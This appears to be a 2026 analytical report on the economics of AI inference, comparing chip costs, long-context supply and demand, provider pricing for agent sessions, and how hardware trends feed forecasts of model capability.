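AMD's results depend on the model and the speed. On Kimi K3, MI355X beats the GB300 rack on output per dollar when requests take 40 to 60 seconds. It also does so at some speeds on GLM 5.3, another large open model. Both results use ATOM, which Quilici and colleagues say most AI laboratories avoid because it lacks many features. With SGLang, Nvidia is up to five times cheaper on GLM 5.3 at 150 tokens per second per user.

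Serving DeepSeek-V4-Pro at 50 tokens per second costs 48% more per token on AMD's MI355X than on Nvidia's B200, according to SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Inference Costs*. The newer B300 costs 10% more than the B200. These rankings can change within days. AMD matched the B200 on cost for this model until 21 August, when improvements to vLLM put Nvidia ahead.

In *AWS Challenger*, Chen, Shan and Gao (2026) find that Trainium3 beats every chip except Vera Rubin on output per dollar, at every speed they tested. They credit this to Amazon's cheap supply chain and the chip's design, which reaches its peak memory bandwidth even when it reads small pieces of data. Trainium3's weak point is the wait for the first token. Google's TPUs also match or beat GB300 on cost in some of their tests.

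These comparisons use SemiAnalysis' estimates of what it costs to own and run each chip. Amazon and Google benefit directly when they use their own chips, but their customers pay whatever the two companies charge. OpenAI has also reported that its own chip, Jalapeño, beats GB300 on power efficiency and response speed. OpenAI ran those tests itself, against a chip that Nvidia had already superseded (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's Jalapeno chip outperformed the GB300 on power and speed*).

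### What the tests leave out

All three benchmarks run open models, because outsiders can't install GPT, Claude or Gemini on their own hardware. SemiAnalysis treats Kimi K3 as a stand-in for Anthropic's largest models, which it thinks have a similar number of parameters. Nesov guesses that Claude Mythos 5 has about 10 trillion, more than three times as many as Kimi K3. If he is right, the closed models need larger systems than these tests suggest. Their caches could be larger or smaller than those of any open model.

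The benchmarks keep a set number of sessions running, but real demand rises and falls. A provider has to pay for chips that sit idle at night, so its cost per token will be higher than the best measured figure. AgentX also caps pauses at five minutes and doesn't yet allow caches on flash, so it can't measure what happens when a user returns the next morning.

The made-up text in AgentX is a problem for speculative decoding because a draft model may predict it unusually well or badly. The organisers therefore fix the number of predictions the main model accepts. This makes the comparison fairer but gives vendors less credit for better draft models.

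Running tools also takes time and processing power. AgentX inserts a pause where the tool ran, and Artificial Analysis plans to add tool execution. TEAS, a benchmark from the University of Edinburgh and Imperial College London, already measures how much time is spent running the model and how much is spent waiting for tools. EPCC's *TEAS Bench* (2026) reports that the cheapest chip is rarely the fastest. A British government agency funds the project, which makes it less dependent on chipmakers.

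None of the tests goes beyond a million tokens, so we can still only calculate whether a system could serve the 100-million-token contexts that Patel and Pope discuss.

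## Whether the supply of long-context computing keeps up with demand

New chips and better software make tokens cheaper, but customers can still run into limits if demand grows faster than operators install chips. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated how many tokens the world's newest Nvidia chips could produce and concluded that a shortage was likely, particularly for the long contexts that agents need.

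Epoch AI counted 1.9 million GB200 and 1.5 million GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025, enough for about 48,000 racks. It then scaled up its single-rack model, assuming all the racks served Kimi K2.6 and applying the correction factors for real systems. With 1,000 output tokens per request, the racks could produce 20 billion output tokens per second for inputs of 8,000 tokens, 6 billion for 25,000 and 500 million for 128,000. For each person on earth, that is about 7 million output tokens a month with the shortest inputs and 150,000 with the longest.

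These chips make up only about 40% of the world's AI computing speed, so the full supply is larger. But laboratories also use many of the same chips for training and research, which the estimate does not account for.

### Why longer inputs cut output so sharply

Increasing the input from 8,000 tokens to 128,000 makes it 16 times as long but cuts output 40-fold. To show why, the table gives the time one request takes up on a GB200 rack, with Epoch AI's correction factors and a threefold speedup from speculative decoding.

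| Input tokens | Arithmetic on the weights | Attention during prefill | Reading the cache during decode | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 1.2 ms | 0.3 ms | 0.6 ms | 2.1 ms |
| 25,000 | 3.6 ms | 2.7 ms | 1.7 ms | 8.0 ms |
| 128,000 | 17.6 ms | 70.0 ms | 8.7 ms | 96.3 ms |

Between the first and last rows, the work on the weights and the cache reads each grow about 14- or 15-fold, roughly in line with the input. Attention work during prefill grows with the square of the input length, so it increases 256-fold. The total grows 46-fold, close to the 40-fold drop in Epoch AI's rounded figures. On these assumptions, the chips run short of arithmetic capacity at long context well before they run short of memory bandwidth.

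The result depends on Epoch AI's simplifying assumption that every request is a single exchange, so the system has to process the whole input from scratch. In the agent sessions that SemiAnalysis recorded, a well-run system could take more than 95% of the input from its cache. If 95% of a 128,000-token input came from the cache, the request would take about 17 ms instead of 96 ms, and the same racks could produce nearly 3 billion tokens per second instead of 500 million. Operators would need storage for the caches of waiting sessions, and other agents may get fewer cache hits. Still, the figure of 500 million is probably several times too low for agents.

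### How much demand there is

Nobody publishes the worldwide demand for tokens, so Epoch AI relies on four rough measures.

| Measure | Reported figure | Output tokens implied | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, all products | 1.2 billion tokens per second | 130 million per second | Many requests are probably short search summaries |
| All providers, from the technology newsletter Exponential View | 40 quadrillion tokens per quarter, or 5 billion per second | About 560 million per second | Mixes models of every size |
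| Meta | 60 trillion tokens in a month, for 85,000 employees | About 1 million per employee per day | One heavy user, which may not be typical |
| Apple | Up to $300 a day for some software engineers | 5 to 25 million per engineer per day | A spending limit, which engineers may not reach |

The first three figures seem to combine input and output, so the third column requires a guess at the ratio. Epoch AI assumes 8 input tokens per output token at Google, and the table applies that ratio to all providers. For Meta and Apple it assumes 25 input tokens per output token. Apple's figure is a range because it depends on the model used, since $300 buys about five times as much output from Kimi K2.6 as from Claude Opus 4.7.

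Epoch AI estimates worldwide demand from the company figures, a count of about 30 million software engineers, and a survey in which 47% of developers said they used AI daily. If these daily users consumed as much per person as Meta's employees or Apple's engineers, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens per second.

The top of that range is hard to believe. It requires 14 million engineers to spend $300 a day each, or more than $1 trillion over 250 working days. Anthropic's annual revenue rate was reportedly approaching $45 billion in May, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

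The bottom of the range has a different problem, which is that Epoch AI compares it with the supply at 128,000 input tokens but calculates it by assuming that Meta's requests average 25,000. If Meta's requests averaged 128,000, the same 60 trillion tokens would contain only about 180,000 output tokens per employee per day. Worldwide demand would be about 30 million tokens per second, far below even the 500 million that the racks could supply. The shortage at long context therefore appears only towards the upper end of the demand estimate.

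### Growth rates

Epoch AI bases its case for a shortage more on growth than on current levels. It estimates that the world's capacity to serve a model of fixed size grows 3.4-fold a year, the rate at which total computing speed has been growing. Memory bandwidth has grown faster, at 4.1-fold a year, but this makes little difference in Epoch AI's projections. The table suggests that this is because the system spends most of its time on arithmetic when it processes every input from scratch.

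Google's token count and the count for all providers have both grown about tenfold a year. (The figures for Meta and Apple are single snapshots, so they don't show growth.) If demand grows tenfold a year and supply 3.4-fold, the ratio of demand to supply almost triples each year. With 25,000-token inputs, the racks can now produce 30 times the low estimate of demand and 1.5 times the high one. Demand would catch up in about three years under the low estimate and in less than five months under the high one.

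But the tenfold growth is in tokens served, and companies can't serve more tokens than the chips can produce. If capacity for a fixed model grew 3.4-fold while output grew tenfold, companies must have made up the difference with smaller models, better software, more cache reuse or chips moved from other work. Counting cached input also makes demand appear to grow faster than the work, since cached tokens take much less chip time than new ones. The count also leaves out requests that customers never made because of a quota, so it could either overstate or understate the growth in demand.

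### The November estimate

The newer estimate of supply is higher. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li combines chip sales with Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index to estimate that capacity to run agents, across all chips sold to date, grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while the chips' 8-bit computing speed grew 2.6-fold.

In May, Epoch AI estimated how much output a particular model could produce on Nvidia's newest racks, then projected growth from trends in computing speed and bandwidth. Li instead adds up the Index scores of every type of chip. Replacing old chips therefore counts for much more in Li's total, because a GB300 scores about 25 times as high as an H100 but does only 2.5 times as much 8-bit arithmetic.

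Gains can't continue at this rate without another large improvement in chips. In a hypothetical fleet of 100 H100s and 20 GB300s, adding 96 GB300s would increase computing speed 2.6-fold and capacity for agents fivefold. If the operator then raised computing speed 2.6-fold again, still with GB300s, capacity would grow only about threefold, because the H100s already provided little of it. Li also expects growth to slow. Vera Rubin could bring another jump, but Epoch AI notes that Nvidia had not yet recorded any Rubin sales in the quarter that ended in July.

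Growth in computing speed has fallen below the 3.4-fold a year that Epoch AI used in May. According to Epoch AI's sales data, the total stock grew about 3.3-fold a year from 2022 and reached the equivalent of about 20 million H100s at the end of 2025. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the computing speed of the chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 but only 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If sales keep growing at that rate, growth in the total stock will eventually slow to 2.5-fold a year. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations.

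Other suppliers could make up part of the difference. Broadcom, which produces Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, with a combined computing speed equal to that of 2 million H100s. That was double the computing speed it shipped in the previous quarter, according to *AI chips*, Epoch AI's collection of hardware data.

The November estimate implies a less severe shortage of long-context computing than the May figures do, but still a shortage. If demand grew tenfold a year and capacity 4.6-fold, the ratio of demand to capacity would still more than double each year. With 25,000-token inputs and the low estimate of demand, demand would overtake supply in a little over four years instead of about three. With the high estimate, it would do so less than two months later than the May figures imply.

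### Efficiency, smaller models and higher prices

Both estimates assume the model stays the same, but providers keep replacing their models with cheaper ones. According to Epoch AI, the cost of inference at a given level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Even a 9-fold annual fall would more than close a threefold annual gap between demand and supply.

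Design changes can greatly reduce the rack time a request needs, especially when the context is long. For the earlier request with 128,000 input tokens, 95% of them already in the cache, the same method implies that a model with DeepSeek-V4-Pro's attention and active parameters would need roughly a quarter of the rack time that Kimi K2.6 does, even though it has about 50% more active parameters.

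These savings help customers who are content with a fixed level of performance. Kimi K2.6 scores 152 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Bogaart and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* gives a recent rate of 14 points a year, so the difference is about 19 months of progress. Customers who always want the best model may not benefit if that model keeps getting larger.

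Epoch AI expects everyday users to move to smaller models, which soon match what the largest can do today, and companies to pay high prices for the largest models where the results justify it, as in programming. The number of agents the world can run depends heavily on which models they use. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives an upper bound of nearly 2 billion, but only if they use cheap models.

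Cheaper tokens create more demand. A task that wasn't worth paying for last year may be worth it now, and people give longer jobs to agents as they become more reliable. Efficiency gains can therefore ease a shortage of computing for existing work while new work takes up the chips they free.

Providers could also balance supply and demand by raising prices. Epoch AI estimates demand at current prices, and some of that demand would disappear if providers charged more. A shortage would then make tokens from the largest models expensive, but anyone willing to pay could get them without waiting. This works better for customers who pay by the token than for subscribers. Providers have added more expensive plans but kept most subscription prices the same, so one that runs short of chips is more likely to tighten subscribers' quotas.

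Higher prices also encourage investment, but a data centre that draws a gigawatt takes about two years to build. Spending on AI chips and data centres was already approaching $1 trillion a year in May and consumed most of the operating profits of the large cloud companies, so these companies can hardly triple it to match a surge in demand.

A single AI laboratory can increase its computing faster than the world total grows by renting chips from others. OpenAI and Anthropic probably used only 15–20% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025, and the five best-equipped developers together used less than half. If the two companies' computing grows a third faster than the world's, as OpenAI's did, their share will double in two and a half years. This could postpone a shortage for their customers while making chips scarcer for everyone else.

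### Signs of shortage in 2026

By May, Anthropic had cut its peak-hour usage quotas and was rewarding customers for off-peak use. It had also agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, equivalent to about 300,000 H100s, and part of another, for up to $15 billion a year. The deal suggests that xAI had many chips to spare while Anthropic badly needed more. The hourly price of renting an AI chip had already risen by about 30% that year, which Epoch AI attributes mainly to growth at OpenAI and Anthropic.

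Rents rose much further by November. DoNews' *英伟达GPU租赁价普涨，B300上涨超60%，中国算力获取承压* (2026), a machine-written summary of Nvidia's earnings call, reports that customers were renewing multi-year leases on Hopper chips, the H100's generation, at twice the original price, and that B300 rents had risen more than 60% since the chip's launch. Nvidia also reported that cloud companies were running at full capacity and that a nearly 60% fall in the cost of a token since May had led customers to use more computing.

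Nvidia benefits if people believe its chips are scarce and keep their value. But if its account is right, the Hopper renewals are strong evidence of a shortage. Customers would normally expect a discount on a chip several years old, especially one with a twenty-fifth of the GB300's capacity for agents. They would be unlikely to pay double if they could easily get newer chips.

Prices at the end of November were still high, though they no longer all moved in the same direction. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) lists the B200 at $9.52 an hour and the B300 at $10.85. These are implied prices, and large customers may pay less, but the B200 figure is more than twice the $4.00 that SemiAnalysis gives for the similar GB200. The B300's fall covers only one week, so it is weak evidence that supply is catching up.

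Chip rents reflect scarcity for every purpose, including training, where the computing used for leading language models has grown fivefold a year. They don't show how much of that scarcity comes from long contexts. But long requests are an obvious thing for a provider to limit if it has to cut back. A request with 128,000 tokens takes up about eight times as much rack time as one with 8,000 new tokens, even with 95% of its input in the cache, and 46 times as much without the cache.

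## What long context and frontier models cost

Most AI companies sell long contexts at ordinary prices despite high chip rents. In December 2026, Anthropic charges the same price per token for a request of 900,000 tokens as for one of 9,000, and Google's list prices for its Gemini 4 models don't change with length. Of the four companies in the table, only OpenAI charges more for long prompts to its best model.

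Prices are in dollars per million tokens, and "cached input" is the price of a cache hit.

| Model | Context window | Input | Cached input | Output | Surcharge for long input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1 million | $8 | $0.20 | $40 | None |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1 million | $4 | $0.20 | $20 | None |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1 million | $2 | $0.10 | $10 | None |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.05 million | $8 | $0.40 | $40 | Above 272,000 tokens, input and cache cost 2×, output 1.5× |
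| Gemini 4 Argon | 1.05 million | $4 | $0.20 | $20 | None listed |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, off-peak | 1 million | $0.66 | $0.022 | $1.98 | None listed |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, off-peak | 1 million | $0.22 | $0.007 | $0.66 | None listed |

The Claude prices come from Anthropic's *Pricing* as of mid-November. The Gemini prices took effect on 1 December, according to Google Cloud. A footnote on Google Cloud's page still mentions higher rates above 200,000 tokens, but the Gemini 4 price tables contain no such rates, so the footnote probably refers to older models. DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* gives its prices as of September. The GPT-6.2 Astra figures come from a software directory, TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* (2026). The GPT-6.2 Astra surcharge has the same form as the GPT-6 Astra surcharge in OpenAI's own October price list, *Flagship models*.

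### How surcharges have changed

In 2025, Google doubled the input price of Gemini 1.5 Flash for prompts above 128,000 tokens. Gemini 2.5 Pro's threshold was 200,000 tokens, above which the price per million tokens rose from $1.25 to $2.50 for input and from $10 to $15 for output, according to Google's *Gemini Developer API Pricing*. Anthropic used the same threshold and ratios for Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, whose prices rose from $3 to $6 for input and from $15 to $22.50 for output.

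The companies' surcharges for long context then diverged. Anthropic dropped the surcharge for two models in March 2026, announcing the change in *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6*. By then OpenAI was charging extra above 272,000 tokens for GPT-5.4, and it kept that threshold for GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Google kept its surcharge on Gemini 3.1 Pro but listed none for Gemini 4, released in October.

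Anthropic has since brought a surcharge back for its cheapest model. Claude Haiku 5.5 costs 10 cents per million input tokens for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens and 50 cents for longer ones, and the prices of output and cached input also rise fivefold. Attention and cache reads make up a larger share of the cost of running a small model, which may be why Haiku has a surcharge and the larger Claude models don't.

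These surcharges apply to the whole request. With GPT-6.2 Astra, 272,000 new input tokens cost $2.18, and one more token raises the price to $4.35. Caching doesn't keep a request under the threshold, at least with Haiku 5.5, because Anthropic counts cached tokens towards the request's length.

Cached input has become much cheaper relative to new input. It cost 25% of the input price for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 10% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 5% for Gemini 4. Anthropic charges 10% for most of its older models, 5% for Opus 5.5 and 2.5% for Fable 5.2. OpenAI lowered its rate from 10% for GPT-6 Astra to 5% for GPT-6.2 Astra. For an agent that sends its whole history at every step, this discount matters more than the ordinary input price.

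### A coding agent with 200 steps

Suppose a coding agent takes 200 steps. In each step it receives 2,000 tokens of new material, such as a file or an error message, and writes 500 tokens. By the end, its context has grown to 500,000 tokens, of which it wrote 100,000.

Because the agent resends its growing history at every step, the average request contains about half the final context, and the total input is roughly:

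> total input = number of steps × final context ÷ 2

That comes to about 50 million tokens, a hundred times the length of the final context. If every step hits the cache, about 49.65 million of those tokens are read from it, and only 0.5 million cost the full input price, or slightly more if they are written to the cache.

| Model | Total without cache hits | New input, with hits | Cached input | Output | Total with cache hits |
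|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $405 | $5.00 | $9.93 | $4.00 | $18.93 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $203 | $2.50 | $9.93 | $2.00 | $14.43 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $688 | $7.27 | $33.86 | $4.91 | $46.04 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | $203 | $2.00 | $9.93 | $2.00 | $13.93 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, off-peak | $33 | $0.33 | $1.09 | $0.20 | $1.62 |

Cache hits make the session 14 to 21 times cheaper. Even so, cached input is the largest cost for every model, from 52% of the bill for Fable 5.2 to 74% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Output has by far the highest price per token but makes up at most about a fifth of the bill.

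GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 have the same prices for new input and output, but the session costs more than twice as much with Astra. Part of the difference is Astra's higher price for cached input. The rest is the surcharge, which applies from the 110th step and adds about $17.

The session would cost about $61 at the prices Anthropic charges for some older models, which are $10 for input and $50 for output, with cached input at the usual 10% of the input price. Most of the saving since then comes from cached input, whose price fell from $1.00 to $0.20.

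The calculation assumes that no cache expires. Anthropic's standard cache lasts five minutes, so the agent can lose its discount while waiting for a slow test or an absent user. Near the end of the session, a cache hit with Fable 5.2 costs about 10 cents, while writing the whole context to the cache again costs about $5. Anthropic also sells a one-hour cache, which costs twice the input price for each token written, compared with 1.25 times for the standard cache. Using the one-hour cache throughout would add $3 to the cost of the session, less than a single expiry near the end would add.

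If Kimi K2.6 accepted contexts this long, a rented GB200 rack would need about 1.1 seconds to process the 500,000 tokens once and about 5 seconds to read the cache while writing the output. These estimates use Epoch AI's correction factors. At $288 an hour, the rack time would cost 50 cents. The old context also accounts for most of this hardware cost, but the chips read it for every output token, while the customer pays for it once per step. The customer therefore pays far more for the history of an agent that takes many short steps than for that of an agent that writes the same amount in a few long steps, although the decode work is similar.

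### The hourly cost of an agent

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, has analysed the hourly cost of AI agents, which can be compared with a person's pay for the same work. If the 200-step session did eight hours of a programmer's work, Fable 5.2 would cost $2.40 an hour. If the agent succeeded only half the time and had to start again after each failure, the cost would double.

Longer tasks can cost more per hour even when token prices stay the same. In a 400-step session, the context would grow to a million tokens. New input and output would double, but cached input would quadruple, because there would be twice as many requests and each would be twice as long on average. With Fable 5.2, the session would cost about $58 for 16 hours of work, or $3.60 an hour, which is about 50% more per hour than the shorter session.

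Compaction limits this growth. If the agent replaced its history with a short summary halfway through the 200 steps, the session would cost about $14 with Fable 5.2 instead of $19, not counting the cost of producing the summary. With GPT-6.2 Astra, it would cost about $19 instead of $46, because the context would never get long enough to trigger the surcharge. OpenAI's customers therefore have a strong reason to compact before the context reaches 272,000 tokens.

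But the summary may leave out something the agent needs, and rereading files uses tokens too. Anthropic quotes a customer that raised its agent's window from 200,000 to 500,000 tokens and found that the agent used fewer tokens overall. Anthropic chose the testimonial for a product announcement, so other customers may have had different results. Still, it shows that the cheapest context length depends on the task as well as on token prices.

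### Cheaper ability, more expensive models

In *The plunging price of thought* (2026), David Roodman and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI estimate that the cost of a fixed level of AI performance has fallen by 47% a quarter over the past three years, or about 13-fold a year. Stewart reports that this is four times faster than the fall in the cost of DNA sequencing and 18 times faster than the fall for lithium batteries. The 13-fold rate is near the bottom of Epoch AI's earlier range of 9-fold to 900-fold a year.

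Anthropic's Opus 5.5 costs 40% as much per token as its Fable 5.1, but scores higher on all but one of the measures for which the company's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives results for both. OpenAI describes GPT-6.1 Sol, which costs a fifth as much as GPT-6 Astra, as having "near-Astra performance".

Savings on long sessions can be smaller than the list prices suggest. The 200-step session costs $14.43 with Opus 5.5 and $23.66 with Fable 5.1, a saving of 39% instead of 60%, because the two models' prices for cached input are only 5 cents apart.

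OpenAI's best model, by contrast, now costs about six times as much for input as GPT-5 did, and four times as much for output. GPT-5 cost $1.25 for input and $10 for output, and GPT-5.2 cost $1.75 and $14, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.2 ‘Garlic’ with 400K Context Window for Enterprise Coding*. GPT-5.6 Sol cost $5 and $30. OpenAI charged $10 and $50 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, as Caixin's *OpenAI推出新模型GPT‑6 Astra API提价* (2026) reported, and $8 and $40 for GPT-6.2 Astra two months later.

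Anthropic's prices have both fallen and risen. Claude Opus 4.1 cost $15 and $75, Opus 4.6 cost $5 and $25, Fable 5.1 cost $10 and $50, and then Fable 5.2 cost $8 and $40.

The cost of a task also depends on how many tokens the model uses. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* reports that GPT-6 Astra did better than earlier models in several evaluations with substantially fewer output tokens, and that its estimated cost per task was lower despite its higher prices. At full price, GPT-5.6 Sol's output tokens cost 60% as much as Astra's, so for a task that is almost all output, Astra is cheaper only if it uses less than 60% as many tokens as Sol. OpenAI chose the evaluations, and customers whose tasks are already easy for the older model may not save money.

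In long agent sessions, the number of steps can matter more than the price per token. Fable 5.2's input and output cost twice as much as Opus 5.5's, but cached input costs the same for both. If Fable finished the example task in 100 steps, with the same growth in context per step, it would cost about $7, half as much as Opus would in 200 steps. This is because halving the number of steps cuts the cached input to a quarter.

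### What the makers spend

Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Stewart puts the company's annualised revenue in early October at $65 billion, or about $16 billion a quarter. On these figures, Anthropic spent about 60% of its revenue on compute and infrastructure. The true share was probably higher, because revenue was growing quickly and the October rate overstates what the company earned from July to September.

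The $10 billion covers training new models, running research experiments and serving customers. Only the serving part counts towards the cost of producing a token, and the total alone isn't enough to calculate it. The gross margin, which is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, gives a rough range for that part.

| Assumed gross margin | Serving cost per quarter | Share of the $10 billion | Left for training and research |
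|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $8.1 billion | 81% | $1.9 billion |
| 60% | $6.5 billion | 65% | $3.5 billion |
| 70% | $4.9 billion | 49% | $5.1 billion |

The table assumes that computing is the only cost of serving customers. The lowest margin is Epoch AI's guess for OpenAI, and the highest is close to Nesov's guess for Anthropic. The amount left for training and research varies almost threefold between those two guesses.

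A company can therefore make a good profit on each token and still lose money overall. Training and research cost the same however many tokens it sells, so it can accept these losses for a while if it expects its revenue to keep growing. It can also raise prices to pay for the next model, even if the current one costs the same to run.

### Prices that move while costs stay the same

Customers can buy the same model at different speeds and prices. Output from GPT-6.2 Astra normally costs $40 per million tokens, but TrustList lists prices from $20 for slower batch processing to $120 for OpenAI's Ultrafast mode. Ultrafast will cost $240 from March 2027. Anthropic's fast mode for Fable 5.2 delivers output up to 2.5 times as fast for twice the price.

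Faster output costs more to produce, but the price list doesn't show how much of the higher price covers that cost and how much reflects customers' willingness to pay for speed. The planned doubling of the Ultrafast price was announced months in advance, so it looks more like the end of an introductory offer than a sign that costs are expected to rise.

The discounts for waiting are smaller. OpenAI takes 30% off when a customer allows up to two hours for a response, 40% for eight hours and 50% for batch processing. These discounts are consistent with Pope's doubts about a very cheap "slow mode". Discounts of up to 50% could still make sense if the work runs on chips that would otherwise sit idle at night.

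DeepSeek charges double during peak hours, which are roughly the working day in Beijing. A request takes the same arithmetic and memory reads at any hour, so the price difference reflects how busy the chips are.

DeepSeek has also raised its prices for V4-Pro. It earlier charged 43.5 cents for new input, 87 cents for output and about a third of a cent for cached input, so the example session would have cost 48 cents. The session now costs $1.62 off-peak and $3.24 at peak hours. The peak price is almost seven times the old one, but the later version of V4-Pro belongs to the same series and there is no sign that it takes seven times as much computing. The old prices may have been below cost, or DeepSeek may now have more customers than its chips can serve.

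Promotions have a similar effect. Until 30 November, Google returned half of customers' spending on Gemini 4 Argon as credits, so the session cost $7 that day and $14 the next.

Subscriptions further hide the cost of long contexts. When Anthropic removed its surcharge in March, it also included the million-token window in several Claude Code plans where it had previously cost extra. OpenAI exempts people who use Codex through a ChatGPT account from its long-context charges. If the exemption covers GPT-6.2 Astra, the example session would use about $29 of a subscriber's allowance instead of $46. The monthly fee only has to cover the average cost of a subscriber, so someone who works with half a million tokens every day may cost the company more than the fee, while someone who asks a few short questions costs it very little.

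Prices for stored caches can be just as hard to interpret. Google lists a price of $4.50 an hour to store a million tokens with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and between 50 cents and $1 for most of its small Flash models. At Kimi K2.6's cache size, keeping a million tokens in the HBM of a rented GB200 rack would cost about 75 cents an hour, and ordinary memory or flash storage would be cheaper. Either Gemini 3.1 Pro has a far larger cache than Kimi K2.6, though there is no sign of this in its other prices, or Google charges several times what the storage costs.

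## How hardware trends enter forecasts of capability

Forecasters use the same figures for memory, bandwidth and rack size to predict what AI models will be able to do. Better chips can let a laboratory serve larger models, run more reinforcement learning, give models a longer working memory or run more agents at once. Each forecast also needs an assumption about how computing translates into ability, and that assumption is usually much less certain than the hardware figures.

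A common measure of AI ability is the time horizon, developed by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, gives the same tasks to a model, and estimates how long a task must take people for the model to fail half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that horizons on METR's largely software tasks double about every 3.6 months, which is a tenfold increase each year. The best public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

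The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But if the human times were wrong by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

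### Larger models

Nesov turns his forecast of model sizes into a forecast of ability by way of effective compute. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) explains this as a way to express better methods as an equivalent amount of extra computing. Nesov's 2028 model takes 15 times as many operations to pretrain as his 2026 model. Its higher ratio of total to active parameters is worth another doubling, but the shortage of training data cancels part of the gain. He can only guess how much:

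> gain in effective compute = 15 (operations) × 2 (higher parameter ratio) × about 2/3 (scarce data) = about 20

Nesov uses older models to illustrate what a factor of 20 means. A twentieth of the 2026 budget is about 6 × 10²⁵ operations. OpenAI's GPT-4o probably took three times that many, but it was smaller than the best size for its budget, and Nesov supposes that the two differences roughly cancel. He thinks OpenAI built o3 and later GPT-5.1 on the same pretrained model, and that GPT-5.1 was about as good as Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The 2028 model should therefore surpass the 2026 model by about as much as Claude Mythos 5 surpasses Sonnet 4.5.

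He expects a smaller step from 2028 to 2031. The training budget grows 11-fold, the parameter ratio stays the same, and the data shortfall rises from 4.5-fold to 15-fold. He estimates this gain at about two thirds of the earlier one on a logarithmic scale, or roughly seven times the effective compute. He compares it to the gap between Mythos 5 and a model halfway between Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6.

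Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 and Mythos 5 the following June. Nesov forecasts that two years of larger pretraining runs will produce about as much progress as there was in those nine months. Even this forecast may overstate the gains from pretraining, because Anthropic presumably also improved its reinforcement learning between the two models. Nesov tries to exclude such differences, but nobody outside the company can measure them.

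OpenAI has since published data that support part of Nesov's reasoning. The data give its models' pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text, before any reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss, as one would expect if they share a pretrained model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. The exception was the larger GPT-4.5, whose loss in early 2025 was about as low as GPT-5.5's in 2026. This fits Nesov's claim that OpenAI could train a stronger model before it had the racks to serve one cheaply.

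Two rough rules convert effective compute into ability. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* estimates that a tenfold increase improves a model by about one standard deviation of human performance, with large error bars. The estimate rests partly on comparing GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on human exams. By this rule, Nesov's factor of 20 corresponds to 1.3 standard deviations. A forum post, *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)*, compares training compute with METR's horizons and finds that ten times the compute goes with tasks five times as long, or 3.2 times as long when it counts only the four GPT models in the data.

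Making pretraining runs 20 times larger over two years would lengthen the tasks that models can complete 4.5- to 8-fold. At METR's current pace, those tasks would become about 100 times longer in the same period. Larger pretraining runs would therefore account for between a third and just under half of the doublings in task length. The share is probably smaller, because the newer models in the forum post's data also had better algorithms.

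### More reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning consists largely of inference, because models generate, and often score, many attempts at each task. Hardware that makes decoding cheaper therefore allows more training attempts. Li estimates that capacity to run agents grew nearly 1.8 times as much as computing speed in the year to mid-2026. If training attempts resemble ordinary agent sessions, capacity for them grew just as fast.

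There is good evidence that this kind of training improves models. GPT-4o and o3 have similar losses but score 127 and 149 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. At the recent rate of 14 points a year, the difference equals about 19 months of progress. Lorica attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning.

The gain may be narrower than it appears from a single index number. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated* finds that progress sped up on three of four measures when reasoning models arrived. All three concentrate on programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers. METR's new tests also include tasks that need judgment, and models do worse on those tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models designed evaluations, METR's staff found none of them useful, and that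 models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Some forecasters expect the benefit to run out. Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons* estimated that horizons were growing tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It predicted a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable part of the computing budget. The reasoning comes down to simple multiplication:

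> growth in computing for reinforcement learning = growth in the training budget × growth in reinforcement learning's share of it

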